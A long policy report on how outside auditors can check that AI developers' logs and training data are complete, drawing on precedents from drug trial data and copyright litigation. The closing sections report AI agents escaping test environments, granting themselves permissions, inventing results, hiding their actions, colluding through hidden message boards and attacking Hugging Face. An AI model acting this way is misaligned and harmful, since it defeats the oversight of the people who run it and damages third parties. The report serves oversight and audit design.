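The test is inexpensive and needs no cooperation from the developer until the final search. But it fails if the developer can recognise the planted conversations, because it can then keep all 60 and delete any others. Accounts that share a payment card or an office network would be easy to spot, as would 60 conversations in the same style on the same afternoon. AI models are increasingly good at detecting when they are being tested, so a developer could also have a model search its logs for likely tests. The auditor would do better to recruit people who already use the chatbot and ask them to save some of their normal conversations.

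A developer with something to hide is also unlikely to delete records at random. If it removed only the few hundred sessions in which an agent misbehaved, 60 planted questions about recipes would all survive. Some planted conversations should therefore resemble those a developer might want to delete, such as a user complaining that an agent erased their files. Planted requests that look dangerous could get the accounts that sent them banned or expose the auditor to legal threats. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protections, called safe harbours, for auditors and researchers who follow good practice.

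The developer should lock its logs against changes before the auditor starts searching. Otherwise, the developer could watch the first few searches and restore the missing conversations before the auditor looked for the rest. If some are still missing, the auditor should ask for an explanation before alleging deception, since the cause could be a server failure or a privacy setting that turns off storage.

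Internal logs are harder to test because outsiders cannot use a staff-only model. An auditor could visit without notice, watch an employee run a task, and look for its record a month later. The developer would know which task the auditor had watched, so this test would mostly detect careless logging rather than deliberate deletion.

### Fixing the logs in advance

A developer can make later deletions visible by making cryptographic commitments to its records as it creates them. These commitments fix the contents of the records without revealing them. In a simple version, the developer deposits a fingerprint of each file with a neutral host as part of divided custody. Fingerprinting individual conversations would show exactly which ones had changed, but 2.5 billion fingerprints of 32 bytes each would take up 80 gigabytes a day.

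A structure called a Merkle tree reduces this to one fingerprint:

1. The developer calculates a fingerprint of each conversation, mixing in a secret random number so that nobody can identify a short message by guessing.
2. Software joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint of each pair.
3. It repeats this until only one fingerprint is left, which the developer sends to the host along with the number of conversations.
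4. If an auditor later asks for a conversation, the developer supplies it with its random number and the roughly 32 fingerprints that connect it to the final one. These take up about a kilobyte.

Changing or removing a single conversation would change the final fingerprint, and the host would already have the original fingerprint to compare it with. If a user asks the developer to delete a conversation, the developer can erase the text but keep that conversation's fingerprint. The auditor can then count the deleted conversations and compare that number with the developer's record of users' deletion requests. If there were a burst of deletions in the week after an incident, the auditor would have reason to ask why.

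Commitments protect only what the developer chose to log. If an engineer turns logging off before a risky experiment, no fingerprint exists to show that records are missing. The method also does not protect records made before it began, so a developer that expects audits in 2028 would have to start now to have a useful history.

### Checking training data against the model

Training data leaves traces in the finished model, which gives auditors another way to look for omissions. ZkAudit proves cryptographically that a dataset produced a given model, but it still requires a great deal of computation for large training runs. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a method that requires less, called proof of training data. The developer records the order in which it fed data to the model and saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. The auditor picks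 a few of these intervals and repeats the training. If the developer has left out much of the data for an interval, the auditor's copy will not match the saved one.

Repeating 1% of a training run costs roughly 1% as much as the original, which could still be more than a million dollars for a large model. Repeated training also does not produce exactly the same results, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could hide a small amount of data within that tolerance. The researchers added a second test that relies on memorisation. A model tends to do slightly better on text it has just seen, so an auditor can check whether a saved copy of the model was trained on the data that the developer says it saw just before it was saved.

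Compute accounting is cruder but needs much less cooperation. Training a standard language model takes about six calculations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers it learns:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, which matches the total that Meta published. If a developer reported the same model size and number of calculations but showed an auditor only 12 trillion tokens, the reported number would be about 30% higher than the formula gives for those tokens. The auditor could then ask what the extra calculations were for.

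This can reveal a large missing dataset or a training run that the developer never disclosed. It would not reveal 200,000 pirated books, which at 100,000 tokens each would add 20 billion tokens, about 0.13% of Meta's total. A developer could also attribute unexplained computing to failed experiments, of which there are always many. The auditor should therefore ask for records of individual jobs and, if the developer rents its machines, compare them with the cloud company's invoices. Reinforcement learning needs separate accounting because much of its computing goes into generating attempts at tasks.

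### Employees who know what is missing

An employee may know about a deleted folder that no statistical test would find. Illinois bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. California has similar protections and lets employees sue over retaliation and recover legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini.

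These protections have two gaps that matter for audits. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which might leave out an engineer who maintains the logs. In Illinois, they also protect disclosures only to state and federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to the auditor. An engineer who told the auditor that a week of logs was missing might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

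An audit contract could fill both gaps by letting any employee or contractor speak to the auditor privately. The auditor could then interview staff chosen at random and ask each which records they would look at first. An employee who wanted to disclose something could do so without attracting attention, and even loyal employees might mention a database the developer had forgotten to list.

### When the evidence never arrives

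An auditor may know that records are missing and still be unable to get them. When evidence is missing in a lawsuit, a court can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its loss. US federal courts may do this for lost electronic records only if that party intended to keep its opponent from using them.

Financial auditors refuse to vouch for anything they couldn't check, but they don't assume that a missing document proves fraud. Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence has two main options. If the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the errors could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion, which means giving no opinion on the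 accounts.

ISA 705 also covers managers who restrict an audit. The auditor must first ask them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for other evidence. If that fails and the problem is serious enough, the auditor should resign or, if that is not practical, disclaim an opinion. The US standard, AS 3105, is stricter about restrictions imposed by the client. If they significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

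AI auditors could adopt most of this. Suppose a developer claims that none of its agents escaped from a test environment in the past year, but it will not release the logs for one week in May. The auditor would ask again and then take the refusal to the board committee that the White House accord requires. If the logs still did not arrive, the auditor would approve the claim for the other 51 weeks and state in the report that the developer had withheld one week of logs. If the developer had withheld logs for half the year, the auditor would give no opinion on the claim. The auditor should assume that the missing logs recorded an escape only if the developer destroyed them after learning of the audit, because a developer may have a legitimate reason to withhold logs but hardly ever has one to destroy them at that point.

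Financial auditors require managers to sign a letter stating that they have provided all the relevant information. If the managers refuse, the auditor declines to give an opinion on the accounts. US law also makes it illegal to mislead the auditor of a listed company. A similar letter from an AI developer would not prove that its logs were complete, but it would make a particular executive responsible for the claim that they were.

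Disclaimers work in finance because they have consequences for companies. The US securities regulator generally does not accept annual accounts without an auditor's opinion, and lenders may demand repayment. An AI developer that received a disclaimer would face no such consequences under the accord. In Illinois, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing, and must describe the information reviewed. An auditor could reasonably read these requirements as permission to disclaim an opinion. But the Act penalises a developer for failing to have an audit, and it is unclear whether an audit that ends in a disclaimer would count. The state could settle this before 2028 by treating a disclaimer that results from the developer's own restrictions as a failure to have the audit.

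## Drug trial data: a precedent in which the data holder is being checked

Many drug and device companies have given outsiders access to the clinical trial records they own, even though a reanalysis may find that a profitable product does not work. These companies are a closer parallel to an AI developer under audit than a biobank is, because they can lose from what the outsider finds.

A drug trial produces records at several levels of detail, and information can be lost between each level and the next. The doctors treating each patient fill in a case report form, which can run to hundreds of pages. The company turns the forms into a dataset and describes the results in a clinical study report, an internal document of up to thousands of pages that it sends to regulators. Most doctors read only a journal article of about ten pages.

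### Why companies began to share

The dispute over Tamiflu, Roche's flu drug, showed how much trial data could be missing from journals. Governments stockpiled the drug, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia, and the UK alone spent £424 million. That belief relied heavily on a paper that pooled ten company trials, only two of which had appeared in journals. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the full reports in 2009 and received them in 2013. They concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A 2015 analysis, paid for by a foundation that Roche supported, did find fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu. Access to the full reports did not end the argument, but it let outsiders test the claims behind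 the stockpiling.

Regulators were changing their rules at the same time. The European Medicines Agency began releasing study reports on request in 2010, and in 2014 it adopted a policy of publishing them for new drugs. It suspended most of this work between 2018 and 2023.

According to Doshi's *Putting GlaxoSmithKline to the test over paroxetine*, AbbVie and InterMune went to court to block the release of trial data. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), by contrast, was the first major drug company to sign a petition calling for all trials to be registered and reported, and in May 2013 it opened a website where researchers could apply for patient-level data.

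### Three ways to share

In the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, Yale makes the final decision on researchers' requests for a company's trial data. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project has handled Johnson & Johnson's trials since 2014. Reviewers at Yale judge each proposal's scientific merit without knowing who submitted it or who is funding it. The company, which does not see the names either, checks whether the data exists and whether it can de-identify the records. Unlike most data access committees, Yale publishes its reviews.

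ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com grew out of GSK's website when other companies joined it in 2014. An independent panel decides on requests. Like YODA, the site normally arranges access to data that others host, according to *Sharing individual participant data*.

Vivli, a non-profit that opened its platform in 2018, hosts the data itself. *Health Data Sharing Platforms* describes it as a neutral body that offers both downloads and a secure research environment. Companies can still control who gets access. Roche leaves decisions to an independent panel, but Pfizer has itself turned down a request.

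| Arrangement | Who decides | Where researchers work | Requests and approvals | Published papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA with Medtronic, 2013–2015 | Yale | Their own computers | 4 received, 4 approved | 2 |
| YODA with Johnson & Johnson, to August 2018 | Yale | A platform the company pays for, with no downloads | 100 received, 90 approved | 12 |
| GSK's website, to September 2013 | A review panel | A remote desktop, with no downloads | 5 approved, 1 under review | Too early to count |
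| Vivli, to October 2026 | A panel or the company | Vivli's secure environment or their own computers | 2,233 received, 1,054 approved | More than 600 |

Vivli (2026) has approved 47% of the requests it has received. Some of the others will have been withdrawn or are still waiting for a decision, so the refusal rate is lower than 53%. Yale had not rejected any of the requests for Johnson & Johnson data, though it asked for changes to 36 of them and eight were withdrawn or closed.

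These approval rates are weak evidence of how companies treat their critics. Only 24 of the 100 Johnson & Johnson proposals aimed to check earlier findings. Most researchers wanted to answer new questions or combine several trials, which seldom threatens the company. Of the 82 projects that had received data by August 2018, only 11 had led to a publication, and 19 had stopped because the researchers ran out of time or could not manage the statistics on the secure platform. Several of Ross's co-authors worked for Johnson & Johnson or Medtronic, so their admission that the platform was hard to use is more convincing than their view that it was reasonable overall.

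Researchers can wait a long time for trial data. A notice in the Roche trial report *Autogene cevumeran with or without atezolizumab in advanced solid tumors* says that access through Vivli takes a few months on average. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a 17-month wait for data from three studies. The researchers asked YODA for the data in May 2020, YODA told them in March 2021 that it was ready to request, and they received it that October. They also asked for a trial whose data Pfizer had bought. Vivli first told them that Pfizer did not have the data and sent them to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights to it. After they cleared this up, Pfizer refused access because it saw too little scientific merit in their approach.

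Sponsors can also exclude whole categories of trial. By August 2018 researchers had asked YODA about 207 Johnson & Johnson trials that were not on its public list, and 83 were unavailable:

- 26 were still running or had ended less than 18 months earlier;
- 25 were outside the agreement, such as early trials in healthy volunteers;
- 17 concerned products that regulators had not yet approved;
- 11 involved a partner company that had not agreed to share;
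- the remaining four or so had practical problems, such as documents that were not in English.

Roche, too, withholds data until at least 18 months after the last patient's visit. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so the delay does limited harm, but it would be far too long for an AI audit.

YODA's agreement forbids researchers from using the data in litigation and requires them to report notable safety findings to the company. The company must by law pass these findings on to regulators. An AI auditor should be able to report directly to regulators, since AI developers have much narrower reporting duties than drug companies.

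### The Medtronic reviews

For its first project, YODA commissioned the research itself. Medtronic sells rhBMP-2, a bone-growth protein that surgeons use to fuse vertebrae. In 2011 critics accused researchers with financial ties to the company of leaving serious side effects out of their papers, and a US Senate committee began to investigate. Medtronic then agreed to give Yale the patient-level data from all its trials of the product, including unpublished ones. Medtronic paid for the work, but Yale chose two teams, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University, to analyse the data separately.

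Both teams published their reviews in June 2013. The York team found that the protein made vertebrae more likely to fuse but reduced pain by too little to matter to patients. The Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft and concluded that early papers had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms. Neither team could determine whether the protein raised the risk of cancer, because so few patients had developed the disease. Since both teams had the same records, readers could tell which conclusions depended on an analyst's choices.

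Yale then opened the data to everyone else, but only four researchers applied. Medtronic stopped offering the data in 2015 because nobody had asked for it since January 2014. If Yale had only opened the data and waited, Medtronic might have got credit for transparency without anyone checking its claims. A regulator or neutral host could likewise commission two auditors to examine an AI developer's records.

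### Study 329: negotiating access

Between 1994 and 1998 SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with major depression in a trial known as Study 329. Doctors gave 93 patients paroxetine, 95 an older drug called imipramine and 87 a placebo. The results appeared in a journal in 2001 under the names of 22 authors, who called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" for this age group.

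An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the trial in 2002 and considered it a failure, because neither drug had clearly beaten the placebo. American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year, according to figures from New York's attorney general cited in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015). The UK advised against using the drug for depression in under-18s in 2003, and the FDA required a warning about suicidal behaviour in 2004.

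Outsiders got the records in stages. New York sued GSK in 2004, and the settlement required the company to post its reports on studies of paroxetine in young people. The report on Study 329 ran to more than 6,000 pages but lacked the case report forms. In 2013 Jon Jureidini, a psychiatrist in Adelaide who had criticised the 2001 paper for a decade, assembled a team to reanalyse the trial. They worked under a *BMJ*-backed initiative that invites outsiders to republish misreported trials if the sponsor will not.

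GSK told Jureidini to submit an analysis plan through its new website. He objected that the plan already existed, because his team intended to follow GSK's protocol, the document that sets out a trial's methods in advance. He eventually submitted a plan copied mostly from the protocol, so GSK's review panel had to judge whether GSK's own methods were appropriate. The panel approved the plan in just over five weeks.

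The case report forms were harder to get. GSK refused at first, saying the forms contained names and other details that could identify patients. The team replied that, in a blank form included in the public report, the patients' initials were the only identifier not already public. Removing them, it said, was "the work of minutes". In November 2013, as *The BMJ* was preparing an article on the dispute, GSK offered to discuss the matter. It later supplied de-identified forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages.

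The company's chief executive had recently promised on television to publish "all the data for all the trials", which must have made it awkward to refuse. Peter Doshi, who wrote the article, was also an unpaid adviser to Jureidini's team. Few auditors of AI developers will have a medical journal's support when a developer cites privacy as a reason to refuse access.

### Working through the "periscope"

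GSK provided the forms only through a remote desktop. Jureidini and Nardo (2014), in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, complained that they had to enter several passwords repeatedly and could use only the software inside a single window. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, report that the team nicknamed the interface the "periscope" and could see only one page of a form at a time. They could not print, annotate or sort pages, or prepare sets for several people to assess independently. In practice one person had to do nearly all the reading.

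The team spent about 1,000 hours reading the forms of 93 patients, roughly a third of the total. Reading all the forms at that pace would have taken about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, so the team chose the 85 patients whom the company had listed as leaving the trial early and eight others known to have become suicidal. This was a sensible way to find harms, but the sample cannot be used to estimate how many side effects the company missed among the other patients.

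In *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis* (Shannon, 2014), GSK's chief medical officer apologised for the team's difficulties and defended the system as a way to advance research. Nothing suggests that GSK designed the desktop to obstruct the team. But an AI developer could grant every request an auditor makes and still prevent a proper investigation by showing transcripts one at a time on a slow, locked-down machine. Time limits would make this worse. Vivli charges a daily fee for its secure environment after 365 free days, according to a notice in *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*, so slower tools may cost a researcher more. An audit contract should specify the tools as well as the data. The tools should include search, private notes and enough simultaneous users for two people to judge the same record separately.

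### What the team found

The company's report already showed that paroxetine had failed to beat the placebo. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52, scores fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Paroxetine's advantage over the placebo was only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance (P = 0.20). The drug also failed on the other main measure and on the secondary measures the team could analyse.

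Le Noury and colleagues' calculations matched the company's, but the team reached a different conclusion because it kept to the protocol. The 2001 paper emphasised four measures that the protocol did not mention, and these were the only measures on which paroxetine had done significantly better. According to the company's report, staff had added them in an analysis plan about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. The team repeatedly asked GSK for this plan but never received it.

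To count the harms, the team needed more detailed records.

| Source | Suicidal or self-harming patients, paroxetine (of 93) | Same, placebo (of 87) | All side effects recorded, paroxetine | Same, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 1 | 265 | 207 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 1 | 338 | 277 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 2 | 481 | 330 |

Several choices had made the harms harder to see. The company's coding system classified suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". The 2001 paper left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. Staff also failed to copy some events from the forms into the company's report. The team read the forms of 31 paroxetine patients and found 159 side effects, compared with 136 in the report for the same patients.

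Part of the increase comes from the team's own choices. They included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs, and they acknowledge that other researchers might classify some of the suicidal cases differently. The team also had possible biases, since Jureidini had done paid work for a law firm suing GSK and David Healy, another member, was an expert witness against the company. To reduce the risk of bias, the team classified events without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and published their working data so that others could challenge them. Strict independence rules might have barred both men from an AI audit, although few other people would have spent years on this reanalysis. YODA's practice of hiding applicants' names gives critics a fairer chance of getting access, but auditors still have to disclose such ties when others must rely on their conclusions.

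### The replies

GSK did not contest the team's conclusion about safety. A spokesperson told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the findings fitted the "longstanding view" that antidepressants raise the risk of suicidality in young people (*Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*). The company did not think the reanalysis affected patient safety, because the label had carried warnings for more than a decade. It also told Reuters that its help with the data reflected its "commitment to data transparency" (Kelland, *Analysis of Antidepressant Paxil Finds Data on Teen Risk Was Held Back*). In 2013 GSK had denied that the 2001 paper was misleading.

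Nine of the original authors expressed "strong disagreement" with the reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015). They disputed how it handled side effects and denied Le Noury and colleagues' charge that a ghostwriter had written most of their paper.

Access to the data let outsiders show what was wrong with the 2001 paper but gave them no power to correct it. The journal that published the paper has still not retracted it. In 2025, soon after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, the journal attached a notice warning readers of concerns about the article. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had no standing to bring it. The journal's own review was still under way at the time.

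### What made companies comply

Companies shared most when somebody could punish them for refusing. A lawsuit led GSK to put its study report online. Medtronic turned to Yale after the Senate started asking questions. In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included its marketing of paroxetine and other drugs. It opened its data website the following year.

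By then GSK had much less to protect. Generic paroxetine had been on sale in the United States for ten years, doctors had known about the risks for nearly as long, and the company had already settled with the government. An AI auditor will usually want records about a product that still earns most of its developer's revenue. GSK's eventual cooperation is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer would cooperate when an audit could seriously damage its business.

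AI developers already face some of the same pressure from litigation. In the New York copyright cases, for example, the court ordered OpenAI to produce internal messages. But courts often keep such evidence confidential, and it covers only the issues in dispute. Plaintiffs must also already know enough to sue.

Regulators have far more power over drug companies than over AI developers. A company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has examined its trials, and GSK told Jureidini that regulators could inspect the complete case report forms even when researchers could not. Most AI models need no equivalent approval, so a developer can usually release a model before answering questions about it.

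Journals put even less pressure on AI developers. Editors can set conditions on drug companies, which want their trials in respected journals because doctors read them, but AI developers mostly publish test results on their own websites. Large customers or insurers could set similar conditions for AI developers.

### Registered trials and unregistered data

Drug companies now have trouble hiding an entire trial. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that the sponsor did not register before enrolling the first patient. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most drug trials and post many of the results. The register entry states how many patients the company plans to enrol and which outcomes it will measure, so anyone can see if no results appear or the outcomes change.

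Erick Turner and colleagues showed in 2008 how useful such a list can be. Companies have to tell the FDA about trials they intend to use in seeking approval, so the researchers compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical literature. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 appeared in articles that made the results look positive, so nearly every trial in the journals seemed to have succeeded.

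GSK's settlement with New York led to a similar list for its own products. The company had to post the results of all its trials, so Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) could analyse a complete set of its paroxetine trials, instead of only the published ones, in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*.

Study 329 predated these registration rules, but its protocol served much the same purpose. It listed the planned outcomes, so the four added ones stood out. The team knew there should be 275 case report forms, and the pages were numbered, so they noticed that at least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they read, including pages 114 to 223 of one patient's form. They could not tell why, but they knew to report the gap.

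Unlike a drug trial, a training corpus has no registered protocol and no fixed size. Developers add and remove data throughout a project, and outsiders don't know how many documents there should be. An auditor has to look for gaps indirectly, for example by comparing the amount of data with the amount of computation used in training.

Safety tests are more like drug trials. A developer could register each major test before running it, stating the model, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a failure. An auditor could then ask for the logs of every registered test and see if any were missing. But a developer could first run the test privately and register it only if the model passed. A drug company would struggle to hide a trial this way, because a trial needs hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, any of whom might reveal it. A developer can test a model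 overnight with no outside witnesses, so a register would work only if the developer's computing records also showed the unregistered tests.

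## What happened when outsiders examined AI developers' records

Outsiders have already examined some AI developers' training data and logs. Authors and news publishers gained access to OpenAI's records by suing the company. METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, gained access by agreement, first for a report on four developers and then to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents.

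| | Copyright suits against OpenAI | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the outsiders | The people suing | The companies, by agreeing to work with METR | OpenAI |
| Where the records sat | Training data on OpenAI's machines; a sample of chats went to the other side | Presumably with each company | OpenAI's premises |
| What the outsiders saw | Training datasets and 20 million de-identified chats | Internal models, their written reasoning and other non-public evidence | About 1,300 test transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
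| What stayed hidden | Users' names and all other chats | From the public, any evidence a company did not approve | The main model, and events outside the agreed dates |
| Who controlled publication | The court | METR, but each company approved its own non-public evidence | METR, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |

### Copyright suits: inspecting the training data

Each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from the other. The authors and publishers who accuse OpenAI of training on their work without permission could therefore choose their own lawyers and experts to examine the company's records.

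In September 2024 OpenAI agreed on an inspection procedure with a group of authors suing it in California, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. OpenAI would load the training data onto a secured computer with no internet connection at its San Francisco office. Inspectors had to show identification, sign a visitor log and accept a confidentiality agreement. They could not bring phones, computers or cameras into the room, and could take limited notes but not copy training data into them. Most of these rules would be familiar to biomedical researchers, but OpenAI was both the data holder and the defendant.

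In New York, the publishers' experts searched the data on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up for them. Lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News told the court in November 2024 that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. They said that on 14 November OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folders and file names. The lawyers said the recovered material therefore could not be used to show where OpenAI had used the publishers' articles, and that about a week's work had to be redone. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the material deliberately. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested, and denied losing any files.

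Whoever was right, the dispute shows that an auditor working on a developer's machine can lose work to an accident or sabotage and may be unable to tell which it was. A neutral host could keep a backup of the auditor's programs and results, which take up far less space than the training data.

### Copyright suits: 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles for real users. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds but had to comply until late September. The order could not restore chats that OpenAI had already erased.

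The publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details and produce all 20 million. Wang declined in December to reconsider, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026.

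Both judges thought that chats without any copied articles could still be relevant, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. They also thought that the size of the sample, the de-identification and the court's confidentiality order sufficiently protected users' privacy. The confidentiality order probably provides most of this protection, since a long chat can identify its author even without a name.

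With the whole sample, the publishers can choose how to search it. OpenAI's search terms might have missed an article that ChatGPT had lightly paraphrased. The sample is also big enough to include fairly rare events. If ChatGPT reproduced a long passage in one of every million conversations, about 20 cases should appear.

A court order gave these outsiders a large random sample of customers' conversations that the developer did not want to hand over, which no voluntary arrangement has done. But the process was slow, and the Times, which sued in December 2023, waited about ten months to search the training data and two years for Stein's ruling on the chats. The New York cases were still pending in November 2026. Anything the publishers learn from the chats will reach the public only through court filings or a trial.

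### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work.

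METR (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside a developer had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments or given themselves extra permissions, and others had invented results or tried to hide what they had done. The report plots the incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it did to avoid detection. Outsiders could not have compiled this list from the public products, because many of the records concerned models and tests that only staff could see.

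METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces part of METR's announcement. A company could therefore have kept an embarrassing detail from the public, though not from METR.

In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, for dangerous purposes. It made 17 recommendations to the company. METR (2025) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public account to OpenAI "for review and approval". This right to approve a whole publication is broader than a right to approve individual pieces of evidence. Readers cannot know whether METR would have written its account differently without the agreement.

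The four companies may have been more willing to share because they took part together, so none had to be the only one admitting that its agents had misbehaved. That incentive would be harder to recreate after an incident at a single company.

### The Hugging Face investigation and its terms

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. It asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to analyse what the agents had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

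No law required OpenAI to invite the outsiders. Goyal and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not even have to report the incident under California's SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents attacked a real company, but they did so during an evaluation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR did the work. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The two organisations reached an agreement on 29 July that limited the team to seven questions:

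1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the exercises contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already suggested for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. It was a fair question, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be hacked in the intended way, which gave agents a reason to cheat. It was also the question most likely to shift some blame away from OpenAI.

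OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the team reviewed came from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, as well as what agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

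### What the team could see

The records were internal test logs, not customers' conversations or training data, so OpenAI did not have to weigh its users' privacy against the investigation. That makes this case easier than most audits of deployment logs would be.

The team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. It had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so it had to ask staff for each dataset. It eventually obtained about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. It also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign of redaction.

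About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the team could not use. OpenAI said that its own researchers had also lost access because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company. But although the team could read what the model had done, they could not test how it would have behaved under other conditions, such as being given a solvable task.

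### Tracing 100 messages

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. The team asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board. OpenAI had assembled these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so they may have over-represented activity it already knew about. The team told OpenAI in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

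On 3 August it proposed a much broader set of records. It also offered to carry on with the records it had if it could describe in its report what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the extra records would take too long to collect.

The team then measured the gaps in the transcripts. If the transcripts were complete, one of them should show an agent writing each message on the board. The team drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each. Financial auditors look for missing sales in much the same way.

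Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of them to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them to the transcripts it had supplied. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

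OpenAI received a draft reporting this gap on 7 August. Five days later, it confirmed the problem and invited the team back to examine a fuller set. This time it supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. A simple rule like this leaves the developer less room to choose which transcripts to share. The team repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages.

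| Result of the final test | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, or probable agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

METR concluded that it now had transcripts for the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. It estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of those agents' activity, because some stopped early or had pieces missing. The first figure is slightly generous on this evidence alone, since a true failure rate of 5% could by chance produce only one failure in 100. The result was still a large improvement on 30%.

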